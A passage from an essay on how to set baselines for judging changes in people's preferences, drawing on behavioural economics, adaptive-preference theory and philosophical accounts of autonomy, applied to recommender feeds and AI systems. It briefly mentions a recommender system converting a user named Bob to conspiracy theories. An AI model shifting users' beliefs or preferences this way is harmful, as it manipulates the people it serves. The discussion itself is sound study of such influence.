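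Many behavioural economists look elsewhere for the underlying preferences, starting from cases in which a person's choices depend on something that seems irrelevant, such as the layout of a cafeteria counter. Cass Sunstein and Richard Thaler judge such choices against what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and complete self-control. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, follow the philosopher Daniel Hausman in calling this approach preference purification. Its idealised chooser resembles the omniscient user with whom Carroll and colleagues began.

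Purification works well when a choice has a clear right answer. If two energy suppliers sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive tariff because the pricing confused him, we can fairly assume he would rather have paid less.

Other choices have no such answer. In an experiment by Daniel Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler, some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. Others were given the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it. Everyone could leave with either the mug or money, but the median valuation was $3.12 among those choosing and $7.12 among those selling. Psychologists can explain the gap, since losses weigh more on people than equal gains, but we can't tell from this explanation whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 too low.

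Infante and colleagues imagine an ordinary man, Joe, who takes the cream cake when it is at the front of the counter and the fruit when the fruit is there. They then imagine SuperReasoner, who is Joe with the intelligence of Einstein, the memory of a supercomputer, the self-control of Gandhi and access to every published fact. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake. However, no known rule of logic or economics determines how much health a given pleasure is worth, so his reasoning may leave the two unranked. He also has all of Joe's feelings, including a pull towards whatever is at the front, and he breaks no rule of reasoning by following it. His choice can therefore depend on the layout, just as Joe's does.

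If a fully rational person must rank every pair of options, SuperReasoner would have to make up a ranking of cake and fruit, arbitrarily if necessary. It would be a stretch to say that Joe had that ranking all along.

According to Infante and colleagues, purification makes sense only if each of us contains a perfectly rational inner agent trapped in a faulty psychological shell. They object that psychology offers no evidence for such an agent. Kahneman had already pointed out that rational choices need a psychological explanation as much as mistakes do, but purifiers explain only the mistakes and take rationality for granted. A purifier could identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective system that some psychologists distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. But on that theory the reflective system evolved later as an addition to the automatic one, so there is no obvious reason to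 expect it could run a person's life alone.

*The Econ within or the Econ above?* (Beck 2023) defends purification without appealing to the inner agent. It relies on structural rationality (whether a person's attitudes fit together) instead of procedural rationality (how she reasons). This avoids the psychological objection, but consistency isn't enough to pick out a baseline. A student would be consistent whether she valued the mug at $7.12 in both situations or at $3.12 in both.

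Infante and colleagues allow economists to adjust inconsistent preferences to fit a model, provided they don't claim to have discovered people's underlying preferences. They compare this to mapping unemployment with a model that gives each job seeker one home. Some people have two homes or none, so the mapmaker has to place them more or less arbitrarily, but the map may still be useful. A preference baseline made this way would be conventional, since a different way of adjusting the data might have served as well.

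### Preferences worked out while answering

The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found that people may not have a settled preference even between two simple bets. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 261 male undergraduates in three experiments to choose between pairs of bets and later to put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair, the P bet, had a better chance of winning. The other, the $ bet, had a bigger prize. In one pair, the P bet was a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, and the $ bet was a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Their average payoffs in dollars are almost identical:

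P bet: 0.99 × 4 − 0.01 × 1 = 3.95

$ bet: 0.33 × 16 − 0.67 × 2 = 3.94.

Someone who prefers the P bet ought to put a higher price on it. But in the first experiment, 127 of the 173 students later put a higher price on the $ bet every time they had chosen the P bet. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found such reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas, as they reported in *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*.

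Lichtenstein and Slovic explain preference reversals by the different ways people price a bet and choose between two. To price a bet, people start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards for the bet's other features, so the size of the prize dominates. A choice between two bets has no natural starting figure. Lichtenstein and Slovic add that one need not call this irrational. In *The construction of preference*, Slovic (1995) concluded more broadly that people often construct their preferences when asked about them. If different ways of asking about preferences produce different orderings, he wrote, "in what sense do they exist?"

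However, the two bets were almost equal in value, and people are probably easiest to sway when little separates the options. Such reversals would be rare if one option were worth $4 and the other $400. Similarly, Kanwal and Tran report that people tend to value an option more after choosing it and less after rejecting it, but that this happens most often when their initial preferences were weak or uncertain. So the evidence for construction is strongest for close decisions. On many other matters, a person may have firm preferences that an investigator can measure, whatever formed them.

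### What institutions teach people to want

Firm preferences are also shaped by past conditions. In *Endogenous Preferences* (1998), the economist Samuel Bowles argued that markets and other institutions influence people's values, tastes and personalities as well as distributing goods. An endogenous preference is one that the economy under study has helped to produce. Bowles drew, for instance, on the sociologist Melvin Kohn's finding that people whose jobs let them direct their own work come to value self-direction more, including in how they raise their children. Kanwal and Tran cite Ronald Inglehart's argument that people's core values reflect the conditions of their early lives, especially economic security, so a society's values change as new generations replace old ones.

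Slovic and Bowles raise different problems for baselines. If Slovic is right about a given preference, it may not be definite until someone asks about it, so there is nothing to compare with a baseline. Even when a preference is definite, an economist can't use it as a neutral standard for judging the institution that produced it if Bowles is right. Removing the institution doesn't provide a neutral standard either, because people who didn't grow up with markets would have grown up with family farming, feudal duties or central planning, and each of these would also have shaped their preferences.

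### Galbraith and Hayek

The economist John Kenneth Galbraith thought that the origin of a want could show how much it matters. In *The Affluent Society* (1958) he described a "dependence effect", in which the process that satisfies wants in a rich society also creates them, passively when people see what their neighbours own and deliberately through advertising. He imagined a man whom demons fill each morning with a passion for silk shirts or kitchenware. We might applaud the man's efforts to get these things, but not if he had bred the demons himself and each purchase made them work harder. Galbraith concluded that producing more private goods was less urgent than it seemed and that rich countries needed more public services.

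Friedrich Hayek (1961), in *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"*, agreed that most of our wants are not innate but denied that this makes them unimportant. He thought that our innate wants are probably limited to food, shelter and sex, and that we learn the rest from other people. Nobody wanted to read Jane Austen before people wrote novels. If that made the desire unimportant, literature would be worthless, and so would the rest of human culture. Schools set out to give children a taste for literature, and we don't think less of the taste for that reason.

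Hayek also accused Galbraith of blurring the difference between influencing wants and determining them. Each producer tries to make people want its product, but its rivals, the example of friends and much else also affect whether they do. Hayek conceded that Galbraith's conclusions would have "some validity" if a producer could deliberately determine what consumers want.

Hayek is right that a want's origin doesn't settle its importance. But Galbraith can still make the weaker claim that satisfying a want is poor evidence of a benefit when the same firm created the want. Suppose an advertisement convinces a man that his teeth are embarrassingly yellow, and his contentment drops from 0 to −5. He buys a whitener from the advertiser and returns to 0. A woman who has never read a novel buys one after reading a review, and her contentment rises from 0 to 5. Each purchase was worth 5 points to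 the buyer, so the sales figures may look the same. Only the woman has gained, but seeing this requires comparing each of them with a life in which neither the want nor the product appeared. That other life need not be free of influence. The example assumes that the same scale of contentment applies before and after the change, which is doubtful in cases like Bob's, where each version of him scores outcomes differently.

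Hayek's point about rival producers is weaker than his point about literature. Twenty toothpaste companies may each have little power over what a consumer wants and still, together, convince him that his teeth look bad. Hayek describes their joint effect as merely one element of the consumer's environment, but it can be a large one even if the companies don't coordinate. His defence also relies on the consumer seeing many competing offers, so it would be less persuasive if one firm controlled most of what the consumer saw.

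### If something has shaped every preference

One baseline can be better than another even if no preference is unshaped. To conclude otherwise, we would have to assume that only being unshaped could make a baseline better than its rivals, and that assumption is false. A surveyor can work out how much rock a quarry has removed by estimating how the hill would have looked without the quarry, even though rivers, frost and farmers have also shaped the hill. Likewise, if someone wants to know how an advertising campaign changed what a woman wants, what she would have wanted without the campaign is a better baseline than her tastes at the age of ten, because that comparison isolates the campaign's effect.

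The preferences she would have had without the campaign don't show what she really wants, just as those she would have had without the feed didn't. Kanwal and Tran similarly regard AI systems' influence on preferences as natural and unavoidable, so they aim to govern it responsibly rather than guarantee neutrality.

### Heights without a natural zero

Surveyors measure altitude from a chosen zero, and countries have chosen different ones. Germany measures from the North Sea at Amsterdam and Switzerland from the Mediterranean at Marseille, so a rock on the border has two altitudes, 27 centimetres apart. But the height of one rock above another is the same in both systems. When engineers were building a bridge across the Rhine at Laufenburg in 2003, they knew about the 27-centimetre difference but corrected for it in the wrong direction, and the two sides came out 54 centimetres apart, a physical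 gap that did not depend on which zero was used.

Measurements of preferences can work in the same way. As with assistants A and B, the gap between the results of two policies stays the same wherever the zero is, because the baseline cancels out. So there is a fact about which policy moves people further towards, say, wanting lower taxes. Researchers can also compare gaps, for example by finding that switching from the first policy to the second makes twice as much difference as switching from the second to the third. That claim requires each one-point step on the scale to represent the same amount of preference. If the scale only puts people in order, researchers can say which policy leaves them further along but not by how much.

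A claim made against a stated baseline, such as "ten points higher than without the campaign", is factual. But the claim that a policy has moved people away from their true wants needs a baseline that is correct, not just agreed on. Measuring more differences won't provide one. Two investigators could agree on how preferences differ between every pair of policies and still disagree about where people's true wants lie, so one could think a policy has moved people further from them while the other thinks it has moved people closer.

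The analogy with height is also limited because all the rocks in a country are measured from the same zero, while each person has her own baseline. Suppose teenagers and their parents both score 60 at the end of a year in which a campaign ran. Without the campaign, the teenagers would have scored 50 and the parents 58, so it moved the teenagers by 10 points and the parents by 2. Nobody could learn this from the final scores, because the baselines differ and so don't cancel out when the scores are compared.

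Measuring a hill does not change its height, but if people construct some preferences while answering questions, the result may depend on the method. One policy might make people choose the P bet more often than another policy does, and also make them put a higher price on the $ bet, which is the long shot. The answer to which policy made people keener on long shots would then depend on whether the researcher asked for choices or prices. This is a more serious problem for claims about differences than the lack of a natural zero, because using the same baseline for both policies does not solve it.

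The analogy breaks down altogether when someone uses the baseline to set a penalty, because a penalty depends on the distance from the chosen point. Suppose a company earns one point for each point of users' interest in politics, p, and a regulator fines it according to the squared distance from a baseline b. The company maximises

p − (p − b)²/20,

which is greatest at p = b + 10. If the regulator measures from 45, the company does best by bringing its users to 55. If the regulator measures from 70, it does best by bringing them to 80. A country that switches its zero from Amsterdam to Marseille has to reprint its maps, but its mountains stay where they are. When the regulator changes b by 25 points, the company has a reason to move its users by 25 points as well.

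## Adaptive preferences and the case against trusting undisturbed change

A baseline without the feed or the advertising campaign is used to measure change against the course preferences follow when nobody interferes. This suits cases where the worry is that somebody will tamper with what people want. But people who can't get something often stop wanting it, and this can happen without any tampering. Philosophers call a preference formed or changed this way adaptive. If a woman has stopped wanting an education because no school would take her, the course her preferences follow without interference is hardly a neutral standard, and a change away from it may do her good.

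### The fox and the grapes

Jon Elster gave the best-known account of adaptive preferences in an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond* (Sen and Williams 1982), and developed it in his 1983 book *Sour grapes*. In the fable that gives the book its title, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour and no longer wants them. Utilitarians judge an arrangement by how well it satisfies people's wants, so they seem to have no objection to keeping the fox away from the grapes. But the fox thinks the grapes are sour only because he believes he can't have them, so his lack of interest can't justify keeping them from him.

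Elster says that adaptive preference change happens "behind my back". Wanting what one can't have is hard to live with, and a psychological drive relieves the tension by weakening the desire. He contrasts this with character planning, in which a person notices that she is frustrated, understands why, and deliberately changes her desires, as Stoics and Buddhists advise. A man in an imperfect marriage might dwell on the faults of the women who rejected him, which is sour grapes, or cultivate the good points of the one who accepted him, which is closer to character planning. Adaptation also tends to overshoot, so that people end up wanting even less than they could have had. But in general, according to Elster, one can distinguish adaptation from character planning only by how the desire was formed.

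People can adapt their preferences without anyone manipulating them. The political theorist Steven Lukes suggested that the supreme exercise of power is to get other people to have the desires you want them to have. Elster replies that rulers may benefit when their subjects are content with little, but that this doesn't explain the contentment. The subjects would find constant frustration unbearable, which is enough to explain why they adapt. So a rule that tests only for interference could detect none in a thoroughly oppressed population.

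The contrast with character planning has proved hard to define. In *Sour grapes and character planning*, Luc Bovens (1992) argues that the planner, unlike the fox, ends up with a coherent set of preferences. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, looks instead at how the preference is explained. He argues that being unconscious can't be what makes adaptation bad, since we seldom consciously form a desire for food or sleep either. He proposes that adaptation is covert, meaning that its explanation would no longer be correct if the person knew about it. The fox can't go on thinking the grapes are sour once he realises he thinks so only because he can't reach them, whereas a character planner can know exactly why she changed and still hold her new preference.

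This is a clear improvement, but it leaves out people who understand how their circumstances shaped their preferences. A woman may know that she stopped thinking about university because her family would never have paid for it. A government that cited her lack of interest as a reason not to offer grants would still make the mistake Elster warned about.

### Tests that need a baseline of their own

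Investigators can rarely watch a preference form, so Elster offers some indirect tests. One is whether the person is free to do otherwise. If a woman wants to stay at home and knows she is free to stay or leave, necessity can't have shaped her want, although something else disreputable may have. This test requires facts about her options, not about what she would have wanted under other conditions. It is less reliable for old wants. If her country opened its universities to women last year, she is now free to enrol, but her lack of interest may have formed during the twenty years when she was not.

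Another test compares how a person ranks things when different options are available. Let P₁ be her strict preferences when the available options are S₁, and P₂ her strict preferences when they are S₂. Elster tentatively proposes that her preferences are autonomous only if there is no pair x and y for which

x P₁ y and y P₂ x.

Under Elster's test, a preference may change into indifference, and indifference into a preference, but a preference may not reverse. Elster imagines a free man who would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard. Once inside, he comes to prefer being a guard even to being free, and ranks being a prisoner last. This reversal fails the test. If he had instead become indifferent between being free and being a prisoner, while still ranking being a guard last, Elster would credit him with truly Stoic self-mastery.

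Learning can reverse preferences too, so Elster needs a way to distinguish it from resignation. He considers a farm labourer who moves to the city and comes to like it. Sending him back to the countryside will probably restore his old preference if he has only resigned himself to the city, but shouldn't by itself restore it if he has learned what city life offers. Elster treats irreversibility as a useful sign of learning but not proof, because addictions can be irreversible as well.

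Most people live with one set of options at a time, so comparing their rankings and testing for reversibility both require counterfactuals. An investigator has to estimate what the labourer would want if he were back on the farm, which means estimating how his preferences would develop under different conditions. Elster's account therefore still needs a baseline, but the baseline is what someone would have wanted with other options rather than what she would have wanted without an influence.

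It also leaves open which options to add. Suppose a girl would rather marry at sixteen than train as a teacher. Her preference might reverse if a secondary school opened in the next village, but stay the same if the only school were two hundred miles away. It then counts as adaptive relative to the first set of options but not the second. Everyone's options are also limited in some way, and we don't usually think that people who have accepted that they won't live to three hundred have been wronged. Neither test explains why a missing school is different.

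### Contentment among people with very little

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum use adaptation to criticise governments and economists who measure welfare by satisfaction. Breakey's *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* separates this criticism from Elster's complaint about autonomy, and it relies on a broader idea of adaptation. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains that people have adapted if they feel better off than their objective circumstances warrant, and that sour grapes is one way this happens. In their introduction to the 1982 volume, Sen and Williams point out that someone under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom. If so, freedom can be valuable to people who don't want it.

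Sen often cited a health survey taken near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described their health as poor or indifferent, but hardly any of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in the region. An official who relied on these answers to allocate medical care would have favored the widowers.

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, Nussbaum (2001) argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy. One of the women she interviewed in India, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln, where women earned less than men for heavier work and had no chance of promotion. Her husband spent his earnings on himself, so she supported the children with hers, and she also did all the housework. Nussbaum reports that none of this struck Jayamma as wrong, and that she saw it as just the way things were and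 didn't waste time yearning for anything else. Nussbaum concluded that Jayamma lacked a sense of herself as a person with rights that others could violate.

Nussbaum also talked with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh. Their village had no reliable supply of clean water. Before a government consciousness-raising programme, they had apparently felt no anger about their conditions and did not think of themselves as malnourished. Afterwards they were much less content, and pressed the local authorities for clean water, electricity and visits from a health worker. If researchers had measured only satisfaction, the programme would have looked like a failure, at least until the water came.

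One could object that these women had preferred clean water all along. A preference is a comparison, and someone can rank clean water above dirty water without craving it or resenting its absence. They would presumably have used a working tap if offered one. If so, the programme mostly changed their beliefs about their health and about what they could demand. The objection seems right about the water, but less so about Jayamma, who may not have ranked a fair division of labour above the one she had. Whether or not their preferences changed, the women's contentment was poor evidence that they were doing well.

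Satisfaction can be misleading in much less desperate circumstances. Elster discusses a study of American soldiers in the Second World War, which found that soldiers were more frustrated about promotion, and less satisfied with their prospects, in the services where the chances of promotion were good. The sociologist Robert Merton thought that frequent promotions had raised soldiers' hopes too high. Elster suggests that they might instead have released soldiers from adaptation, because soldiers could let themselves want promotion once it became a realistic prospect.

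### What happens when nobody intervenes

Elster's main example is the Industrial Revolution in Britain. He supposes that people were content before it, and that industry then improved their material conditions but raised their wants even faster. The invented numbers below fit his description. Each is the population's total satisfaction.

| Judged by | Before industry | Early industry | A richer industrial society |
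|---|---|---|---|
| The wants people had before | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| The wants people had afterwards | 2 | 7 | 12 |

People start with a satisfaction level of 10 in the society they consider the best of three. Industrialization lowers their satisfaction to 7 and changes their preferences. They now long for the third society, which they rate at 12 but can't yet have, and they would hate to return to the old one, which they now rate at 2. A utilitarian who adds up satisfaction must conclude that industrialization was a mistake, because 10 is more than 7. A utilitarian who relies only on rankings can't reach a verdict, because people ranked the old society above the new one before the change and below it afterward.

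Elster rejects the verdict that it was a mistake, arguing that a large gain in autonomy must sometimes outweigh a small loss of satisfaction. Otherwise a government could deal with social problems by handing out tranquillisers. He admits a gap in the argument, since some of the frustration may have come from unrealistic expectations, which a utilitarian could reasonably discount.

Elster also has to explain why the new wants should count as a liberation. Galbraith thought that the industrial system in the rich economies of the 1950s created the wants it satisfied. Elster agrees that the search for more goods eventually turns into a kind of addiction, but he denies that people had reached that point early in industrialisation. This is plausible for families short of food and fuel, but it is still a judgment about which wants are worth having, and Elster can't derive that judgment from the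 levels of satisfaction.

The argument applies to any baseline defined as what happens without intervention. If an unjust restriction has led people to want less, the baseline includes their lowered wants. Keeping people's preferences at that baseline preserves this effect of the injustice, and a policy that undoes the effect counts as causing a large shift. In Nussbaum's village, the acceptance of dirty water is part of the baseline, and the government programme counts as the disturbance.

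That course may already have been disturbed. Jaggar criticises theorists such as Nussbaum and Susan Okin for implying that unjust traditions in poor countries have developed independently of Western practices. If foreign policies or companies helped create the conditions a village has adapted to, then starting the baseline on the day an aid agency arrives means treating the results of earlier interference as the village's natural state.

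Still, not every departure from the baseline is an improvement. A programme that taught the villagers to despise their neighbours would also move them off their undisturbed path. We can still use the baseline to measure how far a programme has moved people, but a small shift is no longer a sign that all is well. There may be another good reason to keep shifts small, since outsiders make mistakes and have interests of their own. That reason depends on how far we trust the outsiders, and it would apply even if the villagers' present preferences were terrible for them.

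Kanwal and Tran, who use a no-intervention baseline in one of their own constraints on AI systems, accept much of this. They call the baseline appropriate for limiting manipulation but "insufficient" where people's existing preference trajectories "encode structural harm", as with discrimination, addiction and violence. In such cases, they write, intervention may be needed to preserve a person's agency. This concession covers many cases, because discrimination is common. A designer would have to make a moral judgment about whether a woman's present path is harmful before knowing whether the baseline is suitable for her, and Kanwal and Tran don't offer a test for making that judgment.

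### An open appeal to flourishing

The philosopher Serene Khader includes that judgment in her definition. In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), she calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if it formed under conditions that are bad for flourishing, and if we believe the person might be persuaded to change it by examining it and living under better conditions. A woman in a household short of food who thinks she should eat last and least could meet all three requirements. A man who has given up hope of becoming a concert violinist doesn't meet the first, since people can flourish without a concert career.

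Elster's tests never mention a good life, which makes them look more neutral, but anyone who uses them has to decide which missing options matter, probably by thinking about what people need. Nussbaum's examples persuade partly because her readers already believe everybody needs clean water. Khader's definition makes assumptions about what people need explicit, so a critic who thinks her idea of flourishing is too Western or too demanding knows what to argue against. She wants a minimal standard, worked out through discussion across cultures.

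An open value judgment can still be circular if it supplies the baseline. Suppose an agency classifies a woman's preference as adaptive because it conflicts with flourishing, changes it, and then reports her move away from an adaptive preference as a success. The report adds very little to the original classification. Khader's last requirement is more informative because the agency could find that women who get enough to eat and time to think don't change their minds. But this requirement is also counterfactual until somebody improves the conditions, and it can mislead because people adapt to new surroundings too. In Carroll and colleagues' example, Bob approved of the conspiracy theories once the system had converted him, but few would take his approval as proof that he had been wrong before.

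### Making the best of it

La Fontaine ends his version of the fable by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. The philosopher Donald Bruckner thinks it often is. His *In Defense of Adaptive Preferences* (2009) argues that many of the preferences other philosophers dismiss as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing. He distinguishes these from the rest by how the person who has them appraises them. Tore Sandven's *Autonomy, Adaptation, and Rationality* (1999) likewise denies that adjusting one's desires to what is possible conflicts with autonomy or reason.

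Suppose a surgeon's mistake leaves a pianist with a damaged hand. She takes up teaching, and after a few years she would rather teach than perform. She shouldn't ignore this preference just because the injury caused it, and Bruckner is right that she can have good reason to act on it. But the hospital can't refuse to compensate her on the grounds that she is happy now. Sen and Nussbaum are right that her contentment doesn't show she wasn't harmed. Bruckner's defence therefore shows that adaptive preferences can be good guides for the people who have them, but not that institutions can treat those preferences as a fair starting point, least of all institutions that caused the damage.

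Another objection is that calling someone's preferences adaptive is disrespectful, because it lets outsiders dismiss what she says about her own life. Uma Narayan has criticised the picture of veiled women as either prisoners or dupes of patriarchy, because many of them bargain knowingly with the conditions they face. Elizabeth Barnes has made a related point about disabled people. When they say they are glad to live as they do, others may put it down to adaptation, but this assumes that their lives must be worse, which they deny.

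Khader replies that an inappropriately adaptive preference need not be a sign of deficient autonomy. A woman who eats last may be making a shrewd bargain to keep her place in a household she can't afford to leave. The label applies to particular preferences, not to her ability to think for herself. It gives an agency a reason to ask her about her situation and involve her in changing it, but doesn't entitle the agency to overrule her. This answers Narayan better than it answers Barnes, since the agency still begins from its own view of which preferences conflict with flourishing.

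In *Conceptualizing Adaptive Preferences Respectfully* (2016), Rosa Terlazzo proposes an account of autonomy that sets requirements for the options open to a person, but not for which one she chooses or how she comes to choose it. For example, two women might both prefer staying at home to taking a job, but one has turned down several good offers while the other lives in a town where nobody hires women. Terlazzo's approach gives us a reason to worry only about the second woman, and to criticize the town's employers rather than her preference.

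This is more respectful, and it avoids having to estimate what the second woman would have wanted in a fairer town. But somebody still has to decide which options people are entitled to, and that is a moral question. Another drawback is that her preference remains suspect because of how other people behave, even if she loves life at home and would have chosen it anywhere. The remedy, though, doesn't require her to change her mind. If the town's employers start hiring women and she still prefers to stay at home, nobody has grounds to discount her choice because she couldn't get a job.

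## Autonomy and authenticity as tests that replace the baseline

Nobody can observe what a person would have wanted under other conditions, and even an accurate baseline may be a poor standard where people have adapted to having very little. Theories of autonomy, or self-government, seem to avoid both problems because they judge a preference by how a person formed it or whether she endorses it. If a feed got a woman interested in politics and the interest is truly her own, perhaps it doesn't matter whether she would have ended the year at 45 or 55 without the feed.

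In *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2003), John Christman distinguishes competence, such as the ability to reason and control oneself, from authenticity, which means acting on desires and values that are one's own. Authenticity is the part that might replace a baseline, because a competent person can still have preferences that somebody else gave her.

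### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt proposed the most influential test of authenticity in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He was writing about free will, but philosophers have adopted his account as a model of autonomy (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Notes to Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy*). It starts from the fact that people have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. For example, a doctor who treats addicts might want to feel a craving for the drug, to understand his patients better, without wanting the craving to make him take it. If he wanted the craving to move him to act, he would have what Frankfurt calls a second-order volition.

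Frankfurt holds that someone acts of her own free will if she does what she wants to do, because she wants to do it, and the desire that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by. He illustrates this with three addicts who have the same irresistible craving. One hates the craving and fights it, so he takes the drug against his will. Another, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to revive the craving if it faded, so he takes the drug of his own free will, even though he couldn't have stopped himself.

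This test can be applied to a video app without knowing what its users would have wanted otherwise. A woman whose interest in politics has risen by 30 points passes if she is glad to be moved by that interest. A man fails if he scrolls every night and wishes he didn't, even if he would have scrolled just as much on a rival app and the induced shift is zero. The test therefore shows whether a person's desires agree with her view of them, and doesn't measure change.

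In *Free Agency*, Watson (1975) objects that a second-order desire is just another desire, so adding one only increases "the number of contenders". He points out that someone could be a wanton about her second-order desires too, not caring which of them wins. If she needs a third-order desire to settle the matter, she will need a fourth to settle that one, and so on.

Frankfurt had anticipated this and replied that when a person commits herself decisively to a desire, no question about higher-order desires remains. Watson found this arbitrary, because it stops the series without explaining why it should stop there. According to Peeters's *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*, Frankfurt later conceded that his idea of decisive commitment was "terribly obscure". He then proposed that a person identifies with a desire if she is satisfied with it, meaning roughly that she has no interest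 in changing it. This ends the regress, since being satisfied doesn't require a further desire.

Watson's own solution was to distinguish what people want from what they value. A person acts freely when her judgment about what is most worth doing determines what she does. That judgment is usually about actions, such as whether to spend the evening reading, and doesn't require her to inspect her desires first. She can reject some of her values, but only on the basis of others, so she can't reject them all at once. This distinction explains better than Frankfurt's hierarchy why some motives have special authority, but not where the values came from.

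What it means to identify with a desire is also not entirely clear. If it means only admitting that one has the desire, an addict can identify with any craving. If it means approving of the desire, people will not be autonomous with respect to many traits that are plainly theirs, since few of us approve of everything about ourselves. Killmister argues in *The Woody Allen Puzzle* that every common version of the endorsement test has trouble with people who are, in her phrase, authentically alienated.

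### Endorsement made to order

An influence that can change what someone wants may also change what she wants to want. As Cyr explains, a popular objection to Frankfurt is that a manipulated person can have exactly the mental structure that is supposed to make her free. Oppression creates a similar problem, because it can affect a woman's judgments about her desires as much as the desires themselves. Frankfurt's later idea of satisfaction makes this worse, since a manipulator who leaves his victim with no interest in changing has made her satisfied in his sense.

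Frankfurt considered a willing addict whom somebody else had deliberately addicted. He thought that both men might be fully responsible when the addict takes the drug. This is more reasonable than it first appears, because the addict can be responsible for what he does even if the other man wronged him. But then the addict's endorsement of his desire can't show whether the influence on him was acceptable, which is what an auditor of a feed or a chatbot would want to know.

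Kanwal and Tran propose a constraint on AI systems, inner coherence, that has a similar weakness. It limits how much the layers of a person's preferences may conflict over time:

Σ_t γ^t D_coh(θ_t, s_t) ≤ ε_coh.

D_coh is the amount of conflict among her preferences θ_t in her situation s_t, γ gives less weight to conflicts further in the future, and ε_coh is the most conflict the system may cause. The formula has no baseline. In their example, someone works to support a family, but the growing demands of the job undermine that commitment. They suggest changing the goal at work so that it serves the family again. A system could satisfy this particular constraint equally well by making the person care less about the family.

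### Which influences are alien

To exclude manufactured endorsement, Gerald Dworkin (1981), in *The Concept of Autonomy*, added a condition: a person is autonomous only when she identifies with the influences that motivate her and that identification meets certain procedural constraints. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, sets out a later version, in which a person must identify with her beliefs, desires and values after critical reflection. This identification must also be procedurally independent, so nothing may influence it in ways that "make the process of identification in some way alien to the individual".

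This limits how she can have come to endorse the desire, so it doesn't require a third-order desire. *Disputing Autonomy* (2008) treats such a limit as one of two main ways to answer the regress. The other is to look for a structure within the will that needs no further support. The limit also addresses manipulation, because if a hypnotist makes a man want to smoke and want to be a smoker, his endorsement doesn't count.

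But the condition comes close to being circular. It says a person's own preferences are those she endorses through a process that is not alien to her, meaning one that is her own. It works for hypnosis only because we already agree that hypnosis is alien. A feed is a harder case because someone who objects to it will call its influence alien, while someone who likes it will compare it to a well-chosen library, and Dworkin's wording doesn't settle the disagreement. The encyclopedia entry makes the general point that independence has no fixed meaning until we know what kind self-rule requires. Reath (1998), in *Autonomy, ethical*, says that theories like Dworkin's must specify this.

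A defender could meet that burden by naming the excluded influences in terms that don't mention autonomy. Lies are one example, because an auditor can check whether an app told a user something false without first deciding whether the user is autonomous. But such a list will probably omit selection, the most characteristic influence of a feed. Suppose a feed shows a woman nothing but accurate reports of violent crime, and she comes to want longer prison sentences. Nobody has lied to her or hypnotised her. To say that the feed misled her, the auditor has to compare what it showed her with a fair sample of the news. That sample is a baseline for information rather than preferences, but choosing it raises many of the same problems as choosing between random and chronological feeds.

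Dworkin later dropped the explicit requirement of identification. His revised account requires, among other things, the capacity to ask whether one identifies with a desire. Under this account, someone can be autonomous despite disliking some of her traits, but a system could influence her answer while leaving the capacity intact.

### Would she have resisted?

Christman turned from a person's present endorsement to the way her desire developed. His *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) starts from the observation that nobody is self-made, so the fact that something shaped a desire can't be enough to disqualify it. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes the three conditions that Christman proposed. In slightly simpler words, a person is autonomous with respect to a desire if

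1. she did not resist its development when she attended to the process, or would not have resisted had she attended to it;
2. her lack of resistance was not (or would not have been) due to factors that inhibit self-reflection; and
3. that self-reflection is minimally rational and involves no self-deception.

The regress doesn't start, because she doesn't need to form a desire about each of her desires. The second condition is also less circular than Dworkin's, because psychologists don't have to decide which preferences are authentic in order to study whether exhaustion or fear prevents people from reflecting.

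The counterfactual in the first condition matters a great deal for recommenders, because hardly anyone watches a feed change her tastes. Unlike a no-feed baseline, Christman's condition keeps the feed in place and requires us to judge only whether the woman would have resisted the change if she had been paying attention to it. Two women might both have moved by 15 points, but one would shrug on learning how the feed worked and the other would delete the app. The verdicts on their shifts would differ, and reaching them wouldn't require knowing where either woman would have ended up without the feed.

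An auditor could look for evidence by showing users how a feed ranks posts and watching what they do. But their reactions depend on how the auditor explains the ranking. A user told that the feed shows her what people like her enjoy may be content with it, while one told that it has learned which posts make her angry may not be, even though both descriptions could be true. The condition also concerns a user's response while the feed is changing her. If the auditor asks after two years, the feed has already changed her, so the auditor would have to estimate what she would have said earlier.

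The condition also gives odd results for children. A boy may grow up to love playing the piano even though he would have quit if he had understood how his parents were drawing him into it. Taken literally, the test implies that his love of playing is not autonomous. A boy raised to obey may never have wanted to resist his upbringing, and whether he passes depends on whether it inhibited his reflection or only gave him different beliefs and values to reflect with.

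Christman has since changed his test. In the newer version, as Weimer (2009) explains in *Beyond History*, a desire is autonomous only if the person would not now be alienated from it after sustained critical reflection in light of an adequate description of its history. This solves the problem of the boy who came to love the piano. But it moves the judgment from the person who went through the process to the person who came out of it, which gives more power to an influence that can shape her reflection.

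### The philosopher whom the dean rewired

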